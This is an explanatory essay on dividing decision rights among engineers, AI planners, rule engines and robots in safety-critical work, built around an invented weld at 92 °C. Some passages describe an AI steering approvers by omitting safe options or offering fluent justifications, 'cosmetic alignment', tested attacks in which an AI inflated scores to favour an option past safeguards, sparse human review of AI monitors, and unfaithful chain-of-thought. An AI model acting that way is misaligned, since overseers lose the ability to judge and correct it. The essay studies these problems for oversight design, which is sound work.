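# Dividing decision rights among people, AI systems, rule engines and robots in safety-critical engineering

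## The decision-makers in safety-critical engineering

Safety-critical engineering is the design, building, operation and repair of things whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as aircraft, railways, bridges, chemical plants and pressure vessels. People now share this work with AI systems that generate designs and plans, software that applies fixed rules, and robots that act on the physical world. This raises the question of how to divide decision rights among them. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a particular question, so that others may act on the answer. Someone or something has to propose a design, check it, approve it, stop the work when something looks wrong and allow it to restart. Someone must also answer for the result and, occasionally, decide whether to grant a waiver, which is an authorised exemption from a requirement in one particular case.

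In a simple division of decision rights, AI proposes and explains, while people approve and bear responsibility. Machines may stop work but may not waive requirements, and one authorised person cannot simply stand in for another. Each of these rules seems reasonable, but each is hard to apply in some cases.

### Hazards, requirements and safe states

Safety-critical engineering differs from other engineering in how rarely its products may fail. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a critical failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous operation, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing and waiting. They argue that applying everyday methods more diligently is not enough either, and that critical systems need different development methods and a different kind of justification.

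Those methods use a few basic terms. A hazard is a circumstance, in the system together with its surroundings, that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching nose-down without a command. A requirement is a condition that a design, product or piece of work must meet, and it may come from law, a standard, a contract or the project itself. Safety requirements are the ones that remove hazards or make them tolerable. Verification shows that the system meets its safety requirements, while validation shows that those requirements deal with the hazards. A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. A factory robot is usually in a safe state when its power is off, but an airliner at cruising height cannot quickly reach one, so switching a system off does not always make it safe.

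People have died when software passed verification but validation missed flaws in its requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failed verification has not caused any modern aircraft accident; the failures were in the requirements. Their worst example is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. The engineers had not allowed for a single sensor being wrong. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

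Safety is also a property of a whole system in its setting, not of a component alone, so an AI model that is harmless in one workshop can be dangerous in another. For this reason, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

People bring judgment to situations that nobody planned for. In a report for the National Research Council edited by Paul Fitts (1951), ten psychologists observed that an experienced air traffic controller can handle an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on others he has seen or heard about. They also observed that someone who has to watch a machine that nearly always works grows bored and inattentive, and sometimes falls asleep. People are also slow. In one experiment, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft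 after they first saw their instruments. Organisations can also waste human judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include a person only to tick a box, with no real provision for that person to disagree.

AI systems, as the term is used here, generate designs, plans, code or analyses from patterns learned in training. They are good at drafting quickly across many subjects. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) lists studies in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produced standard safety analysis documents such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The engineering firm Walter P Moore gave an AI model the American licensing exam for professional engineers, and it passed. But the output can change from one run or model version to the next, and a wrong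 answer may look exactly like a right one. Dan Reynolds, who leads the firm's AI work, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) in March 2026 that this becomes harder to manage as models improve, because when a model is right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% is more difficult to find.

A rule engine is software or hardware that applies fixed, written rules and always gives the same decision on the same inputs. Manheim and Homewood's example is the control of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for any human to supervise. Designers must first write a formalisation, a version of the requirement that a machine can check, that covers every situation in which the requirement matters. The engine keeps giving decisions even in situations the formalisation doesn't cover or when a reading is false. MCAS was a rule engine in this sense, and it applied its rule to bad data.

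Robots move, cut, heat and weld. They offer strength, repeatability and access to places where people should not go. Their characteristic danger is that they physically carry out an error made elsewhere before anyone has reviewed it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, report a case from a consultant on underwater vehicles. Engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. On the next trial the vehicle, worth $5 million, went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The errors were made by the engineers, who skipped a check, and the navigation software, which chose a bad course. The vehicle followed that course until the kill switch, a fixed safety mechanism, ended the run.

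That way of taking the incident apart works for any machine that combines several functions. A welding robot with an AI planner and a rule-based safety controller may arrive in one cabinet under one brand name, yet it contains three of the four kinds of decision-maker. What separates them is the effect of each part's output:

| Part | Output | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A weld path with temperatures and currents, which has no force until something or someone accepts it | AI system |
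| Safety controller | A verdict, permit or block, always the same for the same readings | Rule engine |
| Arm and torch | Motion and heat | Robot |

Product labels are a poor guide to whether something is an AI system or a rule engine. A language model that checks plans against a standard is still an AI system, because it may give a different result for the same plan tomorrow. A relay that cuts the power above a set temperature is a rule engine, even though it contains no software.

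The distinction matters in practice because engineers can establish far more about some parts than about others. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that the tests available for learned components, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, give very low confidence. They recommend pairing such a component with a guard, a simpler and thoroughly verified device that checks the component's behaviour while it runs. A guard helps where a good answer is hard to construct but easy to check, provided someone can specify what a good answer is.

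### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The 1951 report also contains the best-known early attempt to divide work between people and machines, now usually called Fitts's list. Fitts and his colleagues concluded that people surpassed the machines of the day in detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage of information, inductive reasoning and judgment. Machines surpassed people in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deductive reasoning and doing several things at once. The report added that later machines' abilities could not be foreseen. Machines can now draft hazard analyses, which is not routine work, and much of the human side of the list is now disputed.

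Their advice on monitoring has aged better. They wrote that because people are poor monitors, "machines should monitor men", and that equipment should make it impossible to break basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that the railways had long divided the work in a similar way, with people moving the traffic and automatic devices having the main responsibility for watching for collisions.

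A list of abilities does not settle how much a machine should do in a particular job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, offered a scale of ten levels for remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the form that later writers adopted, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
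| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

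*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then split the single scale into four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital monitor, for example, might gather and analyse data automatically and leave treatment to a doctor.

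A scale from manual to automatic does not show who may stop or restart a system or waive a requirement. For example, two robot cells may both be at level 5, where the arm moves only after a person approves the plan. In the first, anyone on the shop floor can stop the arm, but only the shift supervisor can restart it. In the second, only the operator can stop the arm, and it restarts by itself once the readings return to normal. The second cell is more dangerous, even though both are at the same level.

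The scale also implies that the person loses whatever authority the computer gains, yet a worker and an automatic cut-out can both have full power to stop a machine. It also covers only one human and one computer. No number between 1 and 10 can show that a waiver might be available to the engineer responsible for the design but not to the operator at the machine.

Research on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and computer during operation, ran into a version of this problem. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* treats the authority to switch automation on or off as a separate variable from the stage being automated, and notes that each independently affects performance and workload. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, accept that the existing models may not describe what operators actually do in those systems.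 The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, went further and recommended abandoning efforts to define levels of autonomy. The approach that Parasuraman and his colleagues took in 2000, giving each function its own setting, is still worth keeping. In safety-critical work, those functions have to include stopping, restarting and waiving.

### How far firms let AI act

In 2026, safety-critical firms let AI draft code, tests and documents, but have a person review the drafts before they are used. The broadest account comes from Bosch and colleagues, who interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April in fields that included telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and energy. Several of the safety-critical organisations deliberately confined AI to small tasks, such as completing code inside components that people had already defined. Human review before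 action was the default across the sample. Many interviewees expected a gradual move to people monitoring the AI and stepping in only in exceptional cases, but few had made that move.

AI's authority varied with the stage of work, even within one firm. At a maker of driver-assistance systems, AI had little authority over system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Bosch and colleagues grade authority in five steps: assisting with local tasks, acting within a set workflow, acting within a component, taking part in system-level work, and acting across systems and organisations. They place the driver-assistance firm at the second step and found nobody at the fifth. Some of the same researchers had earlier ranked AI maturity on a single scale. After these interviews, they replaced it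 with eight dimensions, which treat the AI's authority and the posture of human oversight separately.

Two smaller studies agree on the main point. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) is based on conversations with ten senior experts at four companies that write software for physical devices. The experts' teams used AI for code, test cases and compliance documents, and engineers validated the output. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven of the companies had not gone beyond AI assistants in production, four used agents for narrow tasks such as code review, and one ran a workflow of several agents. One safety-regulated company required two people to review code.

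The samples are small, were chosen through professional networks, and concern software far more than physical structures. They do suggest that the AI's ability was not the only limit on its use. In four of the twelve companies, experimental AI could already do more than the firm used in production. One safety-regulated firm had a trial system that broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements, with a person evaluating only the end result. It stayed experimental because safety-related use required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which nobody could supply. A more capable model would not by itself remove that obstacle. The trial applied AI to hazards and requirements, the stage at which Bloomfield and Rushby locate the failures behind modern aircraft accidents.

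Looking up information is a more modest use of AI, but it still matters because an engineer who acts on a misreported clause starts from the wrong requirement. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a system that railway engineers use to consult technical standards, and still calls for rigorous validation and a clear fallback.

### A weld at 92 °C

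This invented example compares these powers on one job. A robot is to weld a repair on a steel pressure vessel. The written requirement is to preheat the steel to at least 100 °C before welding, because preheated steel cools more slowly afterwards and is less likely to crack. A crack could make the vessel burst under pressure. The robot is the one described above, with an AI planner, a rule-based safety controller and an arm that carries the torch. An operator, a welding engineer and an inspector also work on the job. Everything else is ready, but the temperature sensor reads 92 °C.

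Suppose the planner generates a proposal to weld anyway, with a fluent explanation of why eight degrees will not matter for this steel. What authority does the proposal have, and how much should the explanation count? Who determines whether the sensor is faulty or the steel is really too cold?

Does the controller need anyone's agreement to block the arm? Who may then let the work resume, and is a reading of 101 °C enough? May anyone accept 92 °C for this one weld? If the welding engineer can, can the inspector do so too, or an equally qualified engineer from a neighbouring project? If the vessel cracks two years later, who is accountable: the person who approved the weld, the employer, or the company that supplied the planner?

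## Decision rights and actual influence

At 92 °C, several people and machines can affect whether the weld goes ahead, but only some of them hold a decision right over it. According to Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, such a right has power because the decision will take effect, with the state enforcing it if necessary. The right can still be narrow. In their example, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money.

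The operator of a welding robot may have the right to stop the arm but not to change the preheat temperature. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning and escalating as separate actions, so permission for one does not include permission for the others.

### Ability, access, influence and responsibility

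Ability means having the skill, information, tools and time to do something well. The planner may calculate cooling rates better than the welding engineer, but that gives it no right to lower the preheat temperature. A newly appointed supervisor may have the right to restart the robot before learning how it behaves.

Access is the technical means to act. If the planner's software account can write to the controller's settings, the planner can change 100 °C to 90 °C whether or not anyone has authorised it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a customer service example in which a language model produces the text "process the refund", a planning component adopts it as the next step, and a tool with access to payments moves the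 money. The output, decision and action are separate events, and each needs its own control. If the software passes the model's text straight to the payment tool as a command, the tool pays the refund without anyone having decided that it should.

Influence is the power to change what the holder of a decision right decides. The planner might offer the engineer three ways to weld at 92 °C but leave out the safest option, which is to heat the steel for another ten minutes. The engineer would still make the choice, but from an incomplete list.

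People can be responsible for a result, meaning they have to answer for it, without having much control over it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes people who must answer for a process whose design they cannot change. Others contribute expertise but have no authority, or have authority but little information.

### Four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why large companies survive even though the people who run them mostly do not own them. They divided a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well the decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification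 and monitoring "decision control".

They argue that different people should handle management and control when managers do not bear much of the loss from a bad decision. Such managers may favour projects that suit themselves, so somebody else should choose among their proposals and check the results. In a large company, the board of directors does this. Auditors apply the same principle on a smaller scale when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments.

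Small firms often combine all four steps. When one person has nearly all the relevant knowledge, splitting the decision would waste it. That person usually also owns the business and so bears the loss from a bad decision, which acts as a safeguard. A machine has no money to lose and cannot be injured, so the safeguard does not apply to it. Even for people, the safeguard is weak in dangerous work, because a burst pressure vessel hurts whoever is standing near it, who may not be the owner. The argument for separating proposal from approval is therefore stronger in safety-critical engineering than in the firms that Fama and Jensen studied.

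The simplest way to map the four steps onto the weld gives each one to the kind of decision-maker that seems to suit it:

| Step | On the weld | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating a weld path with temperatures and currents | AI planner |
| Ratification | Releasing the path for use | Welding engineer |
| Implementation | Welding | Robot |
| Monitoring | Watching the temperature; examining the finished weld | Rule-based controller; inspector |

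This map is inaccurate in several places. Fama and Jensen's monitoring measures the decision-makers, but the controller measures the steel. No bonus or reprimand will improve the planner, and a person still has to record its mistakes and decide whether to keep using it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that the organisation keep adjusting how much authority it delegates to the AI as it learns how reliable the AI is, which could take the place of rewards.

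The controller's verdict at 92 °C does not fit the four steps well either. It resembles ratification because the weld cannot start without it, but whoever entered 100 °C made the choice, perhaps years earlier. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that this kind of power over AI agents often escapes scrutiny. Whoever configures an agent determines its objective, the actions open to it and the data it relies on. Like the levels of automation, the four steps have no obvious place for a stop, a restart permission or a waiver.

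One kind of decision-maker can also take over several steps, as AI systems have at the companies that develop them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that went into use at the company as of November 2026. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all records, flagged or not. People still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model, so ratification remains human. But they depend on AI systems for most of what they know about the work, and an AI monitor may share the faults of the AI it is watching.

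### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how formal authority, the right to decide, can be separated from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. The superior then approves the subordinate's proposal without examining it, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

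In the model, a person with formal authority and an adviser, here an AI, consider several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The person learns the facts with probability E and the AI, independently, with probability e. If the person learns the facts, they decide based on them, whatever the AI proposes. If only the AI learns them, the person follows its proposal. If neither does, no project goes ahead.

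Suppose an engineer has time to investigate one proposal in ten, so E = 0.1, and the AI learns the facts 95% of the time, so e = 0.95:

| Who knows the facts | Calculation | Share of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, with or without the AI | E = 0.1 | 10% | The engineer's own judgement settles the case |
| Only the AI | (1 − E) × e = 0.9 × 0.95 | 85.5% | The engineer follows the AI |
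| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) = 0.9 × 0.05 | 4.5% | The case stays undecided |

The AI settles more than eight times as many cases as the engineer, but the signatures alone would not show this because the engineer signs every approval. Counting how often the engineer overrules the AI would help, although Aghion and Tirole warn that such counts can mislead because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

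The model allows for conflicting aims. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the person's expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value of the project that the person would choose with full knowledge. The symbol α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the share of that value that the person can expect from the adviser's favourite project. If both want the same thing, α is 1, and the expected benefit in the example is 0.955B. If α is 0.8, the benefit falls to 0.784B. The engineer should still follow the AI when uninformed, because the model assumes that α is always above zero, which means that the adviser's favourite is on average better than doing nothing.

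An AI's recommendations may reflect aims that the approver does not share, even though the AI has no salary or career to protect. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested language models on business decisions. The tests covered one model both before and after alignment training, in which a vendor fits a model to chosen values such as safety and honesty. The training made the model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. A firm that buys such a model can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo the training. Park also observes that a system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off.

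The model may also explain why people check so little. The gain from learning the facts is (1 − αe) × B, because knowing them helps only when the adviser would have found nothing or chosen differently. If the person and the adviser want the same thing and e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain falls from half of B to a twentieth. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency reduce checking further, and both are likely to grow as AI gets faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input.

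In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to an organisation with both an AI and a human employee, who investigates less as the AI improves. In their simplest case, an employee working alone always finds the answer. If the organisation adds an AI that finds it half the time and gives the AI the final say, the employee's success rate also drops to half, and together they find the answer only 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, or even one biased against the employee's preferences, because the employee then keeps investigating. The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond to a better AI, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

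### An adviser that guesses

Aghion and Tirole's adviser is never wrong about the facts. It learns either everything or nothing, and it admits when it has learned nothing, because a blind choice could turn out badly for the adviser too. A language model has no such stake in the outcome and may answer just as fluently in either case. If the AI in the example always proposes something, the engineer will approve guesses in cases that would otherwise stay undecided. Out of 1,000 cases, the engineer would follow the AI in 900, and 45 of those proposals would be guesses that the engineer could not distinguish from the rest.

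Following the AI may then be a mistake. Suppose a well-founded proposal saves €1,000 and every guess causes a loss of L. An engineer who follows the AI in a case they know nothing about gains 0.95 × €1,000 and loses 0.05 × L on average, which is worthwhile only if L is below €19,000. If only one guess in ten does damage, the limit rises to €190,000, but a vessel that bursts and kills someone costs far more than that. For such work, an AI whose proposals are well-founded 95% of the time does not justify approval without checking, even if its aims match the engineer's perfectly.

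However, the engineer does not always have to repeat the whole investigation. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options is harmful, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules it out. This works only with what they call hard information, which the superior can verify immediately and without effort. On the weld, the engineer may not know which path is best, but can insist on seeing at least 100 °C on a second, calibrated thermometer. The planner's explanation of why eight degrees will not matter is soft information, which the engineer cannot verify in this way.

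### Responsibility, authority and ability

When an AI has most of the real authority, the engineer who signs may have to answer for decisions that were effectively the AI's. In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for people who share control with machines, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extended it to AI systems in general. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

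responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Blaming people for something they had no right to change is unfair, and giving them a right they cannot exercise competently is dangerous. Exercising a right competently takes time and tools as well as skill. Even a good driver cannot avoid a crash if the car sounds the alarm at the last second.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the rule to make meaningful human control more practical. This idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and holds that people should remain in control of a system and therefore morally responsible for what it does. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it (tracing). In this account, machines can have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility. Formally giving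 someone the final say is not enough, as in one of their examples, where a manager signs off an AI's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that the person's choice must take effect, so that if a doctor corrects an AI's diagnosis, the system uses the corrected version.

Suppose a welding engineer receives 60 plans in an eight-hour shift and needs 20 minutes to check each one properly. The engineer can check only 24 but has authority over and responsibility for all 60, so the arrangement breaks the rule, even though the engineer is fully qualified and works without a break. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E cannot rise above 0.4. If e is 0.95, the AI settles 57% of the cases and the engineer 40%.

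*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the same principle to software, describes two ways to correct such a role. Organisations can supply the missing authority, access, tools and time, or move the responsibility to whoever already has control. For the welding plans, the employer could appoint two more engineers, or accept that whoever set the workload is responsible for the 36 unchecked plans. The employer could also limit the engineer's authority to 24 approvals a shift and let the other plans wait.

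More time will not help an engineer who lacks the skill to follow the planner's argument about how the steel cools. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. They note that buying a physics book does not transfer the physics in it. The employer can bring in someone who understands the argument, or reduce the question to one the engineer can check, such as what the second thermometer reads.

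The rule limits only what an approver must answer for, so a firm cannot use it to avoid responsibility by giving its approvers too little time. The responsibility passes to the managers who decided on the staffing, because they had both the authority and the ability to change it.

The rule is harder to apply when a machine decides who has control. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) predicts that robots will make this decision in many human-robot teams, and cites research in which teams performed better when the AI made it. On ability alone, the robot should then have the authority to decide. But people would still be responsible, even though they had not chosen how control was divided. One solution is an approved envelope, a set of limits that an authorised person fixes in advance. The machine may act within these limits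 without asking each time. The person who fixed them is answerable for them and has to be able to judge them, which may be harder than judging a single weld.

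## Proposing and explaining

A proposal is a design, plan or action put forward for decision. It takes effect only if someone approves it or a fixed rule accepts it. The planner's plan to weld at 92 °C is a proposal, and it can do no harm if the people who receive it judge it well. How well they can judge it depends on what information comes with it, which alternatives the planner left out, and whether the planner's explanation contains anything they can check.

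### What a proposal has to contain

A weld path with a list of temperatures and currents is not enough to decide on. The engineer also needs to know what the plan is meant to satisfy and what it rests on:

| Part of the proposal | On the weld | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement addressed | Preheat to at least 100 °C | To see whether the plan meets it |
| Assumptions | The steel grade and thickness; a working sensor | The plan may fail if one of them is false |
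| Rejected alternatives | Heating for another ten minutes | To see whether a safer option existed |
| Evidence | Thermometer readings; test welds on the same steel | To check the main points without repeating all the work |
| Versions of the tools | The planner's model; the program that calculates cooling | To repeat the calculation, and to find other plans affected if a tool turns out to be faulty |

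Naming the requirement changes the decision at 92 °C. The plan does not meet the requirement, so the planner's proposal is in effect a request for a waiver, which the engineer may have no right to grant.

Software can refuse to pass on a proposal that lacks some of these parts. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues built such a system for machining titanium rotor blades (*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, 2026). Calculation programs produce the critical numbers, because a language model may make them up. Before an engineer sees a recommendation, a separate component checks that it is physically plausible, within safety limits and traceable to its sources.

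### A floating wind turbine foundation

AI systems can now propose designs for large physical structures. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designed the floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model directs the work by turning the written requirements into a specification, choosing which engineering program to run next, and responding when a program fails. The programs, known as solvers, do the physics calculations, including all the stress calculations.

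One program works out the general shape by repeatedly removing material that carries little load and adding it where the stress is high. Another enlarges the shape to suit the turbine. The shape's width grows roughly with the square root of the turbine's power, so four times the power needs about twice the width. A third tries different diameters and wall thicknesses for up to 100 rounds, looking for the lightest version that stays within limits on strength, fatigue, vibration and tilt. The average tilt in operation may be no more than 5°. Simulations of wind, waves and moorings test the result. If a calculation crashes or the design exceeds a limit, the system changes the settings or the dimensions and tries again.

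An automated reviewer then scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search stops when the weighted total reaches 85 and no single score is below 60. The best candidate scored 91. It needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The candidate's estimated cost per kilowatt was also 8.1% lower than TuQiang's.

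Yu and colleagues submitted this design to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team responded with more analysis and some design changes, and the society issued an Approval in Principle.

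That certificate covers only the concept. People still have to do the detailed design, plan the welds and their inspection, and test how the structure behaves in breaking waves. They had also spent about three person-months setting up the tools and calibrating the automated reviewer.

The approval is good evidence that the system can propose a foundation worth developing. It is much weaker evidence that the automated reviewer faithfully predicts professional judgement, as Yu and colleagues say it does. They submitted only their highest-scoring design, so the society never examined one that barely reached 85 or one that the reviewer rejected.

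### A rocket thrust chamber

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that produced a preliminary design for a small rocket's thrust chamber, where the propellants burn before leaving through the nozzle. The chamber had to deliver 500 newtons of thrust from liquid oxygen and kerosene. Before burning, the kerosene cools the chamber by flowing through channels in its wall.

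The agent keeps a design record with five parts: requirements and assumptions, parameters, files such as drawings, evidence, and decisions. A change enters the record only after it passes its checks and receives any approval it needs. Failed attempts go into a separate log, so the rejected alternatives remain available.

The agent started with the mixture of oxygen and fuel that gives the best performance and tried 74 cooling designs for it. None met all the limits. An engineer had already approved trying a mixture with more fuel if this happened, as long as the chamber pressure stayed the same. At 1.09 parts of oxygen to one of fuel, 8 of 70 designs passed. He and colleagues point out that the first result does not prove that the original mixture is impossible to cool, because the search was limited. A proposal should therefore report "none found in 74 attempts" rather than "infeasible".

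The agent then developed two versions of the injector, which sprays the propellants into the chamber. It discarded the version with five nozzles because the oxygen flow through one nozzle differed from the average by 6.5%, above the limit of 5%. The version with four nozzles passed this check and a strength check. It also passed the thrust check, which allowed a deviation of up to 10% from the required 500 newtons, with a simulated thrust of 472 newtons. An engineer who saw only "passed" would not know that the thrust was below the requirement.

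Tracking which result belongs to which design proved important. At one point the agent combined a cooling design with a temperature profile that did not belong to it, and the strength program still returned a pass. The agent later noticed the mismatch, corrected it and repeated the calculation. In a separate test, the researchers changed the mixture ratio from 1.09 to 1.095. The system marked 24 items in the record as out of date, but marked none when the tracking was switched off.

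Engineers confirmed the operating conditions and kept control of requirements, safety limits and the final selection. The whole design is based on simulation. According to He and colleagues, the chamber would still need material tests, flow tests and test firings.

Neither system's choices are fully repeatable. The rocket agent's log records which language model was used, but not its exact release or the setting that controls how much its output varies. Someone could repeat the calculations and still see the agent make different decisions. For regulatory submissions, Yu and colleagues recommend running the whole search several times with fixed versions of the tools.

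### Power over the options

People kept the final decision in both projects, but by then only one candidate was left. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), who work at the bank Santander, argue that this earlier narrowing is a form of power. They define selection power as control over which options exist, which of them reach the decision-maker and how they are presented. In regulated fields where decisions are hard to reverse, they consider it often a greater risk than poor reasoning or wrong aims. They use the term "cosmetic alignment" for systems that follow every formal rule, keep complete logs and give plausible explanations, but still steer the outcome away from what the organisation intended.

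The foundation project's scoring system can illustrate this. The weights below are the real ones, but the two designs and their scores are invented:

| | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.15 | 90 | 90 |
| Steel use | 0.30 | 95 | 80 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 95 | 80 |
| Ease of construction | 0.15 | 80 | 90 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 65 | 95 |
| Total with these weights | | 87.5 | 85.25 |
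| Total with equal weights | | 85 | 87 |

Both designs are good enough to pass. The system would submit A with the real weights, but with equal weights it would submit B, which does far better on fatigue. An approver who sees only A cannot make that trade-off or know that there was one. Whoever set the weights has the power over this choice, so this can happen even if the AI has no hidden motive.

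Human engineers who bring a single design to a review board also influence the decision by choosing what the board sees. The board can ask what else they considered, and they can usually answer. When software has discarded thousands of candidates, the approver needs a record of the best ones it rejected and why it rejected them.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose taking the selection of options away from the AI. A fixed program that does not learn generates more options than necessary. The AI scores them and writes reasons, but cannot add or remove any. Another fixed program discards options that break the rules, keeps those that no other option beats on every criterion, limits the number of similar ones, and picks from the rest in a weighted lottery. Before a person sees the result, a final check requires arguments both for and against each option and shuffles their order. The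 system may also return no option.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this on 15 simulated banking tasks, with attacks in which the AI tried to favour a particular option. With every safeguard on, 45% of the attacks still succeeded. Across all the versions tested, inflating the scores worked 83% of the time, while attempts to manipulate the order never worked. They also measured how far the most favoured option's chance of selection exceeded an equal share. It was 0.81 with every safeguard on and stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 when they weakened or removed individual safeguards, except in two settings so strict that nothing got through. The safeguards therefore did little to spread selection more evenly across the options. The researchers claim only that the AI could no longer guarantee its preferred outcome.

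The safeguards also have drawbacks. The standard version blocked about 1% of runs, but adding one more mandatory disclosure blocked all of them. The extra steps take time, which matters in urgent decisions. The pool of options was small and the tests involved no human decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people would choose better. A follow-up, *Selection as Power* (2026), extends the approach to systems that learn from feedback and limits how much the feedback can change how they select.

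A lottery makes little sense for a pressure vessel, where the engineer wants the best option. But it would help if the AI planner did not control the whole list of options. A fixed program could always show "heat for longer", "check the sensor" and "do not weld today" beside whatever the planner proposes. The engineer would see these obvious safe choices even if the planner left them out, although the program could show only options that someone had thought to list.

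### Three meanings of "explanation"

The planner could also influence the engineer through its explanation. The word covers at least three different things, and at 92 °C the planner might offer any of them:

- **An account of how it reached its answer.** It found an earlier job in which a weld at 90 °C held, and copied the settings.
- **A justification.** This steel contains little carbon, so it is unlikely to crack even if it cools quickly.
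- **Evidence that the engineer can check.** The steel's certificate gives its carbon content, and the records of test welds at 90 °C show no cracks.

A justification can be sound even if the planner never used it, and an honest account of how the planner reached its proposal may describe a bad method. For this one weld, the engineer mainly needs the evidence. The account matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the planner for the next hundred jobs, because it might show that the planner copies old settings without comparing the steels.

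### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, a series of steps that appears to show how they reach the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a condition for the steps to be a real account: whatever in the question affects the answer must do so through them. If changing the steps would not change the answer, they are only a rationalisation.

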